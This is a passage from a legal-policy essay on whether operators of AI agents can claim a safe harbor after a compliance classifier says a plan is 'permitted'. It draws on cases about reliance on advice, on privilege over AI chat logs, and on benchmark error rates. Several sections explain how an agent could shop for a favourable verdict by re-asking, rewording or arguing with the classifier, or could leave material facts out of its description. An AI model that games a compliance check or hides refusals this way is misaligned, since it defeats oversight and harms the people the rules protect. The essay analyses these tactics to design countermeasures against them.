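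Under a comparable rule in British tax law, relying on another person is no excuse unless the taxpayer also took reasonable care. In the Upper Tribunal case *Hill and McCracken v HMRC*, two people had ignored official demands for information. They said their adviser had consistently told them to do nothing because their pension schemes had been wound up. According to Solicitors Journal's *David Hill v HMRC*, they lost on this point because they had not questioned the adviser despite repeated warnings from the tax authority, although they did better in disputing the size of the penalties. In the tribunal's view, people who cannot judge technical advice can still ask about an obvious conflict. An AI agent that receives a regulator's warning after a "permitted" answer should likewise ask again.

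### Courts on advice from AI

Nicholls and Metrey (March 2026), writing for car dealers and finance companies in *The Bot Said It Was Fine*, said they had yet to see anyone avoid liability with that excuse. No later decision appears to have changed this. Courts and tribunals commented on AI advice in 2025 and 2026, but few of their decisions test the excuse directly.

Several cases come from Australian employment disputes. In *Deysel v Electra Lift* (2025), a man asked the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, for more time to bring a claim about his dismissal. He had prepared the claim with ChatGPT and included an extract of its advice. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence Folly Called Out by Fair Work Commission* reports that the commission found the application did not address what he needed to prove, and warned about the danger of taking legal advice from AI. In 2026 the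 commission ordered a man named Khan to pay part of his former employer's legal costs. He had relied heavily on AI to start and continue a claim that he could not win even on his own version of events. HR Leader quotes the commission's deputy president calling the order a "very rare step".

These claimants used AI to bring hopeless claims. None of them was punished for an act after asking an AI beforehand whether it was lawful and being told yes. The decisions show that tribunals do not treat AI advice as a reason for leniency, but they do not settle how a court should treat a careful operator who acted on a clear "permitted" answer.

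HR Leader also reports that an Australian judge named Symons objected more generally that AI "does not hold a practising certificate" and that no Australian jurisdiction authorizes it to give legal advice. If courts adopt this reasoning, even a more accurate model would not qualify as an adviser.

American tax officials have so far mainly warned about accuracy. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* tells taxpayers not to rely solely on AI-generated advice and reminds them that they are responsible for their returns. It cites a newspaper's informal 2024 test, in which two tax companies' chatbots gave wrong or irrelevant answers up to half the time. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is a poor guide to today's classifiers. Wood attributes a stronger position to the service, that AI advice no professional has checked is unlikely to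 count as reasonable. The service's page does not go that far, but Wood's prediction is plausible because the three-part test for reliance requires a competent professional.

### Who can read the exchange

Communications between a client and a lawyer are normally privileged, so the other side cannot demand to see them. A defendant who pleads advice of counsel must give up that privilege, as Seward & Kissel point out. Otherwise the defendant could show the jury the lawyer's approval and hide the emails in which the lawyer expressed doubts. A hotel with a lawyer's letter can look at the prosecution's evidence before deciding whether pleading the advice is worth giving up the privilege.

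An operator that consulted a classifier probably has no such choice. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors, had used Anthropic's model Claude to prepare reports on his possible defense. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read them. He believed he was the first judge in the country to decide the question.

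The privilege covers confidential communications between a client and an attorney for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that the exchanges lacked at least two of these three elements. Claude is not an attorney, and the exchanges were not confidential because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect what users typed and disclose it to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff thought the purpose of the exchanges was a closer question, but he noted that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude and that Claude disclaims giving legal advice. The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers.

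Heppner also invoked the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected this because the lawyers had neither prepared nor requested the documents. A federal court in Michigan had recently ruled differently in a civil case, protecting a litigant who had no lawyer and had used ChatGPT. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* compares the two decisions and supports Rakoff's.

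Heppner wrote to Claude after he had received a subpoena, while the hotel's agent would ask its question before anyone had broken a rule. Applying the decision to the hotel is still a strong inference, because Claude is not an attorney no matter when it is consulted, and the work product doctrine is even less likely to cover a routine question asked without a lawsuit in mind. Prosecutors could therefore probably obtain the hotel's query log whether or not the hotel pleaded reliance. They could then use any earlier "forbidden" answers in it to argue that the hotel knew of the risk.

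An honest operator gives up less by pleading reliance, because the other side can already see the log. But in *United States v. Bilzerian* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York held that a defendant who claims to have believed his conduct was lawful puts his conversations with lawyers at issue. A hotel that pleads reliance on a classifier might therefore have to disclose what its lawyers told it about the feed.

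The hotel might keep the log private by having its lawyers direct the agent's questions. Rakoff suggested that Claude "might arguably" have counted as a lawyer's agent if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists this among the questions the ruling left open, along with whether a non-public AI tool would be treated differently. Even if this made the log privileged, the hotel would have to give up the privilege to plead reliance.

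Deleting the log is a bad alternative. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) describes how the head of the game company Krafton tried to avoid paying up to $250 million to the sellers of a studio it had bought. A colleague warned him that firing the studio's leaders for cause would probably not cancel the payment and might lead to a lawsuit. He then asked ChatGPT, which also replied that the payment would be difficult to cancel. It later drew up a strategy for pressuring the studio, and Krafton followed most of it.

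He admitted at trial that he had deleted some of the relevant chats. Much of their content survived because he had repeated it in messages to colleagues, and the judge relied on those messages in finding that Krafton had broken its contract. Krafton did not plead ChatGPT's advice as an excuse. Doing so would not have changed the finding of breach, which did not depend on whether Krafton thought it was acting lawfully.

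### Three sources of advice compared

The table assumes that the adviser was wrong and that the operator acted in good faith. The entries for a private model are mostly inferences from the cases on lawyers, tax software and privilege.

| | Official statement | Lawyer's opinion | Private model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of authority** | Legal power to interpret or enforce the rule | Professional license and expertise | None, unless the government has authorized the model |
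| **What is protected** | Freedom from conviction, and from penalties or damages where a statute provides for it | Freedom from conviction if the crime requires a guilty intent, and from some penalties | Possibly the same as for a lawyer's opinion, but only as evidence of good faith |
| **Disclosure required** | All relevant facts, to the official | All material facts, to the lawyer; privileged communications, to the other side if the client pleads the advice | All material facts, to the model; the other side can probably obtain the log in any case |
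| **Who answers for error** | The operator, for whatever no defense or statute covers; the government rarely pays | The operator, who may be able to sue the lawyer for malpractice | The operator; claims against the provider are unsettled |

The last row shows part of the reason for treating lawyers better than models. A lawyer who advises carelessly can be sued for malpractice or disbarred, so a client has some reason to trust the advice beyond its confident tone. Nicholls and Metrey point out that AI companies' terms often prohibit customers from using their tools for legal advice. An operator would struggle to persuade a court that it reasonably trusted a classifier for a purpose its provider had prohibited. Customers would have a much better argument if the provider sold the classifier specifically to judge whether acts are lawful and accepted responsibility for its answers.

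## How reliable an answer must be before relying on it is reasonable

People who rely on wrong advice from an official, a lawyer or a tax preparer usually get protection only if trusting it was reasonable. Nobody knows how often a particular lawyer is wrong, so courts look at the lawyer's qualifications and at what the client knew. But a regulator can test a classifier on plans already known to be lawful or unlawful and count its mistakes.

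No court appears to have said how low the error rate must be. One starting point is that American judges often assess negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Suppose the hotel could pay a lawyer $2,000 for a reliable second opinion on a "permitted" answer, and its guests would lose $100,000 if the answer were wrong. The second opinion would be worth buying if the chance of a wrong answer were above 2%.

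### Why the mix of plans matters

In the running example, the rule forbids 100 of the 1,000 plans, and only about 0.6% of the plans the classifier labels "permitted" are actually forbidden, so the hotel could reasonably skip the lawyer. If the rule forbids half of the plans, about 5% of those labeled "permitted" are forbidden, and the hotel should pay for the second opinion even though the classifier's error rates are the same.

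The risk that remains after a "permitted" answer depends on how doubtful the plan was to begin with. The classifier permits 5% of forbidden plans and 96% of lawful ones, so a "permitted" answer always multiplies the odds that a plan is forbidden by 0.05/0.96, or about 1/19. Odds of 1 to 9 fall to about 1 to 173, but even odds fall only to about 1 to 19.

Test scores can hide this, because researchers often balance their test sets. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks about applying rules, some of them from US immigration appeals. Only 20.1% of the appeals in the source records had succeeded, but the benchmark uses 121 successful and 121 unsuccessful ones. A classifier with the error rates in the example would be wrong in about 5% of its predictions of success on the balanced set and about 17% on the real mix.

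A court would also have to decide whose plans to count when measuring how often "permitted" answers are correct. If most hotels ask about routine matters, the overall rate will overstate how reliable the answers are for a hotel that asks only about doubtful ones. The fairest rate would cover plans of the same kind. Few permitted acts ever reach a court, so the provider would probably have to estimate that rate by having experts review a random sample.

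### What tests of legal judgment have found

Early results on the consistency of models' legal answers were poor. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models which side should win in each of 500 federal appeals on which the judges had split. They asked each question 20 times in identical words, with settings meant to make the answers repeatable. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in how the arguments were weighed.

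The wording of a question can affect the answer even more than chance does. After a federal judge consulted chatbots about the ordinary meaning of words such as "landscaping", *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, with each question phrased in nine ways. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only 9 produced the same answer under every phrasing. Some of the phrasings would confuse people too, and most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. But GPT-4, the strongest model, was consistent on only 5 of the 138 disputes. At its best, it predicted the majority view of ordinary readers 83% of the time.

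Newer models do far better on at least one kind of legal question. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked GPT-5 to decide whether Kansas law, which capped damages, or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. They ran eight versions of the case 25 times each, and GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs. Two changes to the prompt made no difference. Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time, while o4-mini scored 79% and GPT-4.1 scored 50%. In the original experiment, 61 federal judges followed the law only 52% of the time.

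These 200 runs cover only one dispute, and half of the versions used a flexible standard that Posner and Saran think may leave judges free to decide either way. The judges' score matters for safe harbors because a human court usually makes the authoritative judgment. A classifier could apply the written law perfectly and still fail to predict the court's ruling. An operator who trusted such an answer and lost would have a good case that they had acted reasonably.

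A model can also score well because it remembers the test questions. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, found signs that models had seen a popular public set of tax questions during training. On yes-or-no questions that required calculation, Gemini 3 Pro scored 99% on the original cases, 86% after the researchers changed the figures in the cases, and 75% after they changed the figures in the statute as well. Paraphrasing the questions that required no calculation made little difference, and GPT-5 scored 90% on them before and after. A regulator should therefore test a classifier on new, secret cases.

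A good average score can also hide poor results on hard questions. On the hardest parts of DeonticBench, the best score for calculating tax was 44.4%. Dou and colleagues chose those questions for their difficulty. They tested models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. *LexRubric* (2026), which tests models on Chinese legal tasks, reports that most strong models do better on exam questions than on consultations, where descriptions of the facts are longer and messier. Agents' descriptions may be messy too, so a test with tidy descriptions could understate the error rate in practice.

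Reliability also depends on the model. *NitiBench+* (2026) compares 33 models on Thai law. Even when given the relevant statutes, the weakest publicly downloadable model scored less than a quarter as much as the best commercial one. A general claim that AI is good at law therefore gives an operator little reason to trust a particular classifier. The operator needs results for that classifier and for the rule in question. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), for example, tests models on a single statute, the EU AI Act. Legal experts assess whether sample AI systems comply with the Act, and researchers compare the models' answers with the experts' assessments.

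### Asking until the answer is yes

Suppose a classifier wrongly permits a forbidden plan 5% of the time and its answers are independent. An agent that asks 20 times about a forbidden plan has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one "permitted". If every agent in the first example did this, about 64 of the 100 forbidden plans would be permitted, along with practically all of the 900 lawful ones. The chance that a permitted plan was forbidden would rise from 0.6% to nearly 7%.

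A model's errors are not independent. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules with exceptions to exceptions. They reran seven scenarios that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong ten times each, and it was wrong all 70 times. (The company behind the paper sells a competing product.) Some answers do change between runs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had a model grade the same non-legal answers five times. Only 2.9% of its verdicts ever changed, all in cases to which it gave nearly even odds.

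Repeating the same question helps a dishonest operator mainly with borderline plans. If, out of 100 forbidden plans, a classifier always permits 3, permits another 4 half the time, and never permits the other 93, its error rate on a single query is 5%. After 20 queries about each plan, it would almost certainly have permitted 7 of them at least once. The expected number would be about 64 if every plan had an independent 5% chance of being permitted on each query.

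Rewording the question or arguing with the answer is more dangerous. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", which means varying the question until the model gives the desired answer. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine leading models on non-legal judgments, most of them chosen because models were likely to be unsure. The models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated the question without meaningful change, but 25% to 71% when the researchers pushed back. Where the right answer was known, most changes under pressure were for the worse. The rates would presumably be lower for clear cases, but an answer an agent got by arguing deserves less trust than the first one.

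### Deciding which answer counts

Agents also have honest reasons to ask twice. The connection may fail, the plan may change, or the provider may release a new version of the classifier. A safe harbor therefore needs a rule about which answer counts, rather than a ban on repeated queries.

Any such rule depends on a complete log. The provider should keep it, because an operator could delete its own copy. Each entry should identify the operator. Competing providers would need to share their logs, because otherwise an agent could ask five classifiers once each. If each had a 5% error rate and their errors were independent, the agent would have a 23% chance of getting at least one false permit.

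The simplest rule is to count only the first answer. This removes any benefit from asking again, but it makes false prohibitions permanent, including the 36 in the first example. An operator should therefore be able to appeal to a human reviewer, or to ask again after changing a material fact, meaning one that could change the answer. The classifier should not be the only test of whether a change is material. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) proposes that a legal AI's answer should respond to legally relevant changes but not to irrelevant ones, and reports that existing systems fall short.

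Alternatively, the provider could run the classifier three times on every plan and return the majority answer. If errors were independent, this would cut a 5% false-permit rate to about 0.7%. But it would not lower the rate in the example with 3 plans that the classifier always permits and 4 that it permits half the time, because the majority of three answers on those 4 plans would still be "permitted" half the time. Requiring all three answers to be "permitted" would cut the rate in that example to 3.5% but block more lawful plans. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) similarly concludes that the value of consistency depends on the voting rule and on the cost of declining to answer. Sending plans with split votes to a human would probably be better.

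Three "permitted" answers from three companies' models may also be only slightly better evidence than one, if models tend to read the law in the same way. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had 26 models grade essays from the Thai bar exam. On points that the grading rules did not settle, 22 of the models adopted the reading that most human examiners preferred, and none adopted the minority reading. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.77 among three leading models and 0.36 among the human examiners.

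A third rule would let an agent ask again if it submitted every earlier refusal with the new question. An operator whose agent hid a refusal would lose its protection. The shared log would make this rule easy to enforce. The rule would work best alongside the first-answer rule, so that a disclosed refusal went to a human reviewer instead of back to the same model.

### What a 1% limit would mean

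O'Keefe and Frazier offer the most concrete figure, a 1% error limit in their sample automatability trigger. The limit applies separately to false positives and false negatives, which for a classifier that looks for forbidden acts are false prohibitions and false permits, respectively. They put both numbers in brackets as placeholders, and the system in their example has the narrower job of deciding whether a law about exporting AI models covers a particular model.

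Limiting the two rates separately is better than setting one target for accuracy. If only 1% of plans were forbidden, a classifier that permitted everything would be 99% accurate but would catch none of the forbidden plans. The table shows the chance that a plan classified as permitted is actually forbidden, for the classifier in the running example and for one that just meets both 1% limits.

| Share of plans that are forbidden | 5% false permits, 4% false prohibitions | 1% of each |
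|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 90% | 32% | 8% |

By the 2% cutoff from the lawyer example, the better classifier is reliable enough to act on when half of the plans are forbidden, but not when 90% are. Repeated queries would also weaken the limit, since 20 independent tries would give an 18% chance of at least one false permit. A regulator that adopted the 1% limits would therefore need a rule about which answer counts when an agent asks more than once.

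It would be hard to prove that a classifier meets the limit. To be 95% confident that the false-permit rate is below 1%, a tester would need to try about 300 forbidden plans without a single false permit. The tester's answer key would also have to be right. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) describes an AI tool that surveyed unemployment law in all 50 states and at first scored 83%. Its score rose to 92% after the researchers found that the Labor Department's official answers omitted valid provisions. Mistakes in the answer key had accounted for nine percentage points of apparent error, far more than a 1% limit allows.

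A classifier could also meet the limit while always failing on one type of plan, if that type made up less than 1% of the forbidden plans. The provider should therefore publish error rates for each type of plan and update them often. Simpson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on one set of scenarios fell from 10% in March 2026 to 1.5% in April, under the same model name. An unannounced change could also make a classifier worse. An attempt to fix the March errors with a revised prompt reduced wrong refusals from 7 to 4 but added 20 wrong approvals.

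### Red flags

A red flag is information held by the agent or operator that gives reason to doubt a "permitted" answer, because it raises the odds that the plan was forbidden in the first place. Suppose the hotel learns something about its data feed that makes the plan as likely to be forbidden as not. If the classifier in the running example then answered "permitted", the risk that the plan is forbidden would still be about 5%. If the information made the plan 90% likely to be forbidden, the risk after a "permitted" answer would be about 32%, and a sensible manager would check further before going ahead. These figures also assume that the agent described the plan honestly to the classifier, which it did not do if it left this information out.

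Contradictory facts are a warning sign that classifiers often miss. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested six models on 91 tax cases and on altered versions of them. The four best models were right on roughly 90% or more of the original cases, and they usually declined to answer if a necessary figure was missing. But when a case contradicted itself, for example by stating that a couple filed both jointly and separately, these models ignored the contradiction and gave the original answer 63% to 76% of the time. When asked only to check the facts, the same models noticed 75% to 83% of the contradictions.

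If the hotel's agent describes the feed as "citywide averages" in one paragraph and "each property's bookings" in another, a "permitted" answer may rest on only one description. The agent could check for such a contradiction with one extra query. In the study, declining to answer whenever the check found a contradiction lowered accuracy on the original cases by at most about five percentage points. An operator that skipped a check with so little downside would have trouble arguing that its reliance was reasonable.

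Another red flag is an explanation from the classifier that rests on a false assumption about the plan, such as that the feed contains only public data. So is a warning from the provider that it has not tested the classifier on the rule in question, or that the classifier handles nested exceptions badly. A refusal from another classifier should also count, as should a new court decision or regulator's warning that arrives after the answer but before the act.

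It is less clear how hard an agent must look. A court could count as known only what the agent or the hotel's staff actually read while planning the act, plus anything a routine check of those materials would have revealed. This would be fairer than counting every email the hotel has ever stored, which a court might do because the agent may be able to search them all. That broader rule would leave large firms with almost no protection, because their archives nearly always contain something awkward.

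## Protection only for an honest description of the act

A classifier evaluates a description of an act, whereas a court later judges the act itself. Suppose the hotel's agent tells the classifier that its data feed contains "published rates" but omits that the feed also contains rivals' unpublished bookings. The answer "permitted" may have been correct for the feed described, but the hotel used a different one, so it seems to have no better claim to protection than if it had never asked.

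That is easy to accept if the hotel lied, but harder if it believed what its agent wrote. Tax authorities and criminal courts have dealt with this problem for decades, and they disagree about how severe the consequences of an honest mistake should be.

### Private letter rulings

An American taxpayer can ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for a private letter ruling, a written decision on how the law applies to one planned transaction. The *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025) sets out the rules for 2026. A request must state all the facts relating to the transaction, including the business reasons for it, and include copies of the relevant contracts. It must also discuss any material fact that appears in an attached document. The taxpayer must disclose earlier requests on the same or a similar issue, even ones that never led to a ruling.

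If the IRS later examines the tax return, its staff must check whether the request described the controlling facts accurately and whether the taxpayer carried out the transaction "substantially as proposed". The IRS will revoke a ruling retroactively if the taxpayer misstated or omitted controlling facts. But if the IRS changes its view of the law, it generally leaves the ruling in force for a taxpayer who relied on it in good faith. The taxpayer therefore bears the risk of mistakes about the facts, and the IRS bears most of the risk of its own mistakes about the law. A safe harbor for operators could divide the risk the same way.

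The taxpayer must also declare, under penalties of perjury, that the request is true and complete "to the best of my knowledge and belief". An honest taxpayer who gets a fact wrong does not commit perjury, but the rule on retroactive revocation has no exception for innocent mistakes. A bad description can therefore fail to earn protection even when the person who gave it does not deserve punishment.

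For a company, the signer must be an officer who has personal knowledge of the facts and whose job is not limited to obtaining rulings. An operator whose agent sends thousands of queries could not have an officer sign each one, but it could have someone who knows the business approve the standard facts the agent uses, such as what each data feed contains.

Other countries limit their rulings similarly. According to the IMF's *Should Taxpayers Be Able to Obtain Binding Advance Rulings?* (2004), a ruling in most countries binds the tax authority unless the law changes or the actual circumstances differ from those in the request.

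### All the cards face upwards

In England, the leading case is *MFK Underwriting* (1990), in which taxpayers argued that the Inland Revenue had gone back on its assurances about how it would tax certain bonds. Lord Justice Bingham said that a taxpayer who wants to hold the authority to an assurance should have put "all his cards face upwards on the table". The case summary *Legitimate Expectation once created not withdrawn* quotes his reason that fairness is "not a one-way street" and that the authority is as entitled to open dealing as the citizen. Four years later, in *Regina v Inland Revenue Commissioners Ex Parte Matrix Securities Ltd*, the House of Lords let the authority withdraw a clearance for a complex investment scheme because the taxpayer had not disclosed everything.

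A description can fail this test even if nobody lied. In 1998 the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing negligence claims, asked the tax authority whether it owed value added tax on the fees of foreign lawyers who acted for its members. Its letter suggested that members usually contacted the lawyers themselves and that the lawyers kept the society informed. The authority replied that no tax was due, but the society's guidelines later showed that it instructed the lawyers, could overrule a member's choice of expert witness, and heard the lawyers' recommendations before the member did.

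Mr Justice Sales (2009), in *Medical Protection Society Ltd, R (on the application of) v HMRC*, decided that the letter had described the members as "in the driving seat" when the society was. HMRC, the British tax authority, could therefore demand about £5.8 million for the three years before it withdrew the ruling. The letter had mentioned that members needed the society's consent to take any step, but Sales thought this was not enough, because officials should not have to infer from a formal right of control how the arrangement worked in practice. The hotel's phrase "published rates" has the same defect, since it accurately describes part of the feed but gives a false impression of the whole.

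*Airline Placement Limited, R (on the application of) v HMRC* (Mr Justice Constable, 2023) concerned a more deliberate omission. A company that trained airline pilots took a £60,000 bond from each cadet. It told HMRC in 2009 that cadets did not pay for their training, because the airline that hired them would repay the bond over time. HMRC agreed that the bonds were not taxable payments for training. But easyJet, the company's largest customer, reduced these pilots' salaries to match the repayments. In pay documents from 2015, a pilot with a bond earned £11,223 a year less than an equally experienced colleague without one, and easyJet repaid that much of the bond each year, with interest.

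A draft of the company's request had mentioned the reduced salaries. The group's finance director asked for those sentences to be removed, commenting that they might indicate that "in effect the Cadet is paying for their training". Constable found the final request inaccurate and misleading. The company replied that an HMRC officer had heard about lower salaries on a routine visit, and that a related request in 2002 had mentioned them. Constable was not persuaded, since HMRC should generally be able to assume that the request and its attachments contain everything that matters. Tax Journal's *R (oao Airline Placement Ltd) v HMRC* reports that the court dismissed the company's claim, leaving it with a tax assessment of £10.7 million.

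An AI agent can leave similar evidence in its working notes. If the notes mention unpublished bookings but the description it sent does not, a court will want to know why. By Constable's reasoning, it also would not help the hotel that another department of the agency already knew what was in the feed.

The English rule is ambiguous about innocent mistakes. Constable's summary of the law requires the taxpayer to disclose all the material facts "known to him", which seems to excuse leaving out facts the taxpayer did not know. But the same summary denies protection for materially inaccurate statements and makes no exception for innocent ones. HMRC's *Find out about the Non-Statutory Clearance Service* sets the stricter rule that customers can rely on HMRC's advice only if their information was "accurate and complete" and they carry out the transaction exactly as they described it.

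### Search warrants

American police get much more latitude. An officer who wants to search a home normally describes the evidence in a sworn statement to a judge, who decides whether to issue a warrant. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court let prosecutors use what police had found in a search, even though another court had later decided that the evidence did not justify the warrant. The Court's reason was that the officers had reasonably relied on the judge's approval. Asking a judge for a warrant closely resembles an agent's query to a classifier.

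*Franks v. Delaware* (1978) limits the protection a warrant gives the police. An officer's sworn statement had reported conversations with two people at a suspect's workplace who, according to the defense, had never spoken to the officer. The Court ruled that the police lose the benefit of a warrant if the officer lied or recklessly disregarded the truth, not if he was merely careless, and if the rest of the statement would not have justified the search. Lower courts treat omissions similarly, by adding the missing facts and asking whether the corrected statement would still support the warrant.

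Under a footnote in *Franks*, the police cannot save a warrant by passing one officer's lie through a colleague who does not know that it is false. *Leon* also refuses protection if the sworn statement contained so little information that no reasonable officer could have trusted the resulting warrant. A hotel whose agent wrote only "we plan to use a data feed" would not have lied, but it should not get protection either.

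In two later cases, officers relied on other people's mistaken records. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), an officer arrested a driver because a police computer showed a warrant that a court had canceled 17 days before. The mistake was apparently a court clerk's, and the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the marijuana the officer found. *Herring v. United States* (2009) applied the same rule to a police error. A neighboring county's sheriff's office had failed to remove a canceled warrant from its database, and the Court excused this as isolated negligence. It added that evidence would be excluded if police had kept records recklessly or knowingly made false entries.

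By analogy, a hotel that trusted its vendor's data sheet would keep its protection even if the sheet was wrong. The analogy is imperfect because the vendor earns money from selling the feed, while a court clerk gains nothing from an arrest. A vendor with a history of inaccurate data sheets would also be a poor source to rely on without checking.

There is a better reason to give operators less latitude than police officers. Excluding evidence can free a guilty person, so the Court does it only if it expects a real deterrent effect on the police. Denying the hotel a safe harbor does no comparable harm, because it leaves the hotel under the same law as everyone else. In her *Herring* dissent, Justice Ginsburg argued that liability for negligence gives people a reason to take more care, which is a basic premise of the law of civil wrongs. Her argument also applies well to businesses.

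O'Keefe and Frazier seem closer to the tax authorities. They would deny their safe harbor to a firm that gave the compliance system "incomplete or misleading information" or knowingly manipulated it. They apply "knowingly" only to manipulation, so an innocent omission might cost a firm its protection, though they do not discuss this.

### Testing whether a fact was material

Almost every description contains some inaccuracies, and most do not matter. Constable asked whether there was "a real possibility" that the true fact would have made a difference to HMRC's decision. To answer, he had to study internal emails from 14 years earlier, which showed that the official who advised on the ruling had "wavered between one view and another". Constable therefore concluded that one corrected fact could well have changed the result.

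With a classifier, a court can repeat the decision:

1. Take the stored description and correct only the disputed fact.
2. Submit the original and the corrected description to the stored version of the model that gave the answer, with the same instructions and settings.
3. Repeat this many times and compare how often each description gets the answer "permitted".

Suppose the classifier answers "permitted" in 20 of 20 runs when given the original description, "published rates", but in only 1 of 20 when given the corrected one, "published rates and rivals' unpublished bookings". The omission was clearly material. If the corrected description had also got "permitted" 20 times, correct information would not have prevented the classifier's mistake. The hotel should then normally keep its protection, just as a warrant survives under *Franks* if the true part of the sworn statement was sufficient.

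A legislature might still deny protection to an operator that lied about a fact that turned out not to matter. An operator that lies about a fact presumably expects it to matter, so it can hardly claim to have relied on the answer in good faith.

The test prevents arguments from hindsight. After a scandal, the classifier provider will be tempted to insist it would never have approved the real plan, and the hotel will insist the omitted detail was trivial. Running the old model provides much better evidence than either claim. But the test only shows what the classifier would have answered, so a court still has to decide what the law required.

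This test works less well if the classifier's answers vary between runs. Suppose the original description gets "permitted" in 19 runs out of 20 and the corrected one in 12. The corrected description would probably still have been permitted, so the fact was not material under a strict reading of "would have changed the answer". It was material under Constable's standard, because there was a real possibility of a refusal. His standard seems fairer here, since the bad description is the reason nobody knows what the answer would have been. A regulator could set a threshold, such as treating a fact as material if including it raises the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points.

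Twenty runs are also too few for a close case. If 12 of 20 runs return "permitted", the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. With 120 out of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%, and the extra runs cost very little.

Models sometimes change their answers when only the wording changes. An enforcer could therefore describe the corrected fact in alarming language and then blame the fact for a refusal that the language caused. To prevent this, the court should test several neutral wordings of the corrected fact, including one from each side, and leave the rest of the description unchanged.

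An agent may leave out a fact that seemed irrelevant to everyone at the time. Suppose a court decides in 2028 that a feed is unlawful if its vendor also advises a rival hotel, which no earlier decision had suggested. The 2026 model would probably still answer "permitted" if the description included the vendor's other client. The test would then protect the hotel, which seems right, since nobody could have expected its agent to mention the fact. But the 2026 model might also answer "permitted" despite a fact that any competent lawyer would have noticed. And an enforcer who adds enough odd details will eventually find one that changes the answer for no good reason. The test result should therefore create only a rebuttable presumption, which a court can reject if the fact plainly did or did not bear on the rule.

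Nobody can run the test if the provider has deleted the old version. The provider needs to keep the model with its instructions, settings and any documents it used, because a change in any of these could change the answer. If the provider didn't keep them all, a court could ask human experts how the omission from the description would have affected a decision. In a case about penalties, the court could reasonably give the operator the benefit of the doubt, since the operator did not control the provider's storage.

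### How much fault should cost the operator its protection

Once a court finds that a description was materially wrong, it has to decide whether the reason for the error matters. A rule could withdraw protection for any material inaccuracy, as the IRS does. It could instead withdraw protection only for carelessness, or only for knowing or reckless falsehood, as in *Franks*. The three standards give different results in three versions of the hotel's case.

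In the first version, nobody at the hotel knew about the unpublished bookings, because the vendor's data sheet listed only published rates. In the second, the hotel's revenue manager knew about them but gave the agent only a sales brochure that did not mention them.

In the third case, the feed did contain only published rates when the agent described it on June 1. The vendor added the unpublished bookings on July 1 and announced the change in a technical notice on July 20. A manager first read the notice on August 10, and the hotel used the feed for 92 days, until August 31.

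| | Any material inaccuracy | Carelessness | Knowing or reckless falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody at the hotel knew** | No protection | Protected if the hotel made reasonable checks | Protected |
| **The manager kept the fact from the agent** | No protection | No protection | No protection, if the manager's knowledge counts |
| **The feed changed after approval** | Protected for 30 days | Protected for 49 days | Protected for 70 days |

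Withdrawing protection for any inaccuracy seems harsh if nobody knew the description was wrong. The hotel asked the classifier and described the act truthfully as it understood it, but would lose its protection because of the vendor's mistake. A carelessness standard would depend on what the agent could easily have checked. If page 140 of the vendor's contract listed the data's sources, a busy human manager might have an excuse for missing the list, but an agent that can read the whole contract in seconds would not.

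Agents also sometimes make statements without a source. If the agent had assumed that the rates were published, it would be hard to say that it knew the statement was false. A court could still call the statement reckless, since the agent presented it as fact without any basis. Under the carelessness standard, the court would not need to decide what a model knows or believes.

In the second version, only the hotel was dishonest. If only the agent's knowledge counted, any operator could protect itself by keeping its agent uninformed. The law should therefore treat the agent and the operator's staff as a single describer, following the footnote in *Franks* about the lie passed on by an innocent colleague. This could go too far in a large hotel chain, where a technician in another country might know what a feed contains without knowing that anyone uses it to set prices. It would be reasonable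 to count what the people responsible for the plan knew and anything others deliberately kept from them.

Carelessness seems to be the best of the three standards for penalties. It protects a hotel whose vendor deceived it, but not one that never checked. Damages are different, because the guests who overpaid had even less chance than the hotel to discover the mistake. If a safe harbor limits damages at all, any material inaccuracy should be enough to restore the guests' claims.

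### Drift from the approved plan

In the third version of the case, the agent's description was accurate at first but stopped matching the act. Agents are especially prone to this because they revise their plans as they work. An agent with permission to use a feed for weekday rates might find that the feed also predicts weekend demand and start using it for weekend rates too.

The two tax authorities differ slightly in how closely the act must match its description. HMRC requires customers to carry out a transaction "exactly" as described, while the IRS asks whether they did so "substantially". If HMRC's wording were taken literally, the hotel could lose its protection because its agent updated prices at seven o'clock instead of six. The IRS will also revoke a ruling on a continuing activity if the controlling facts change during it.

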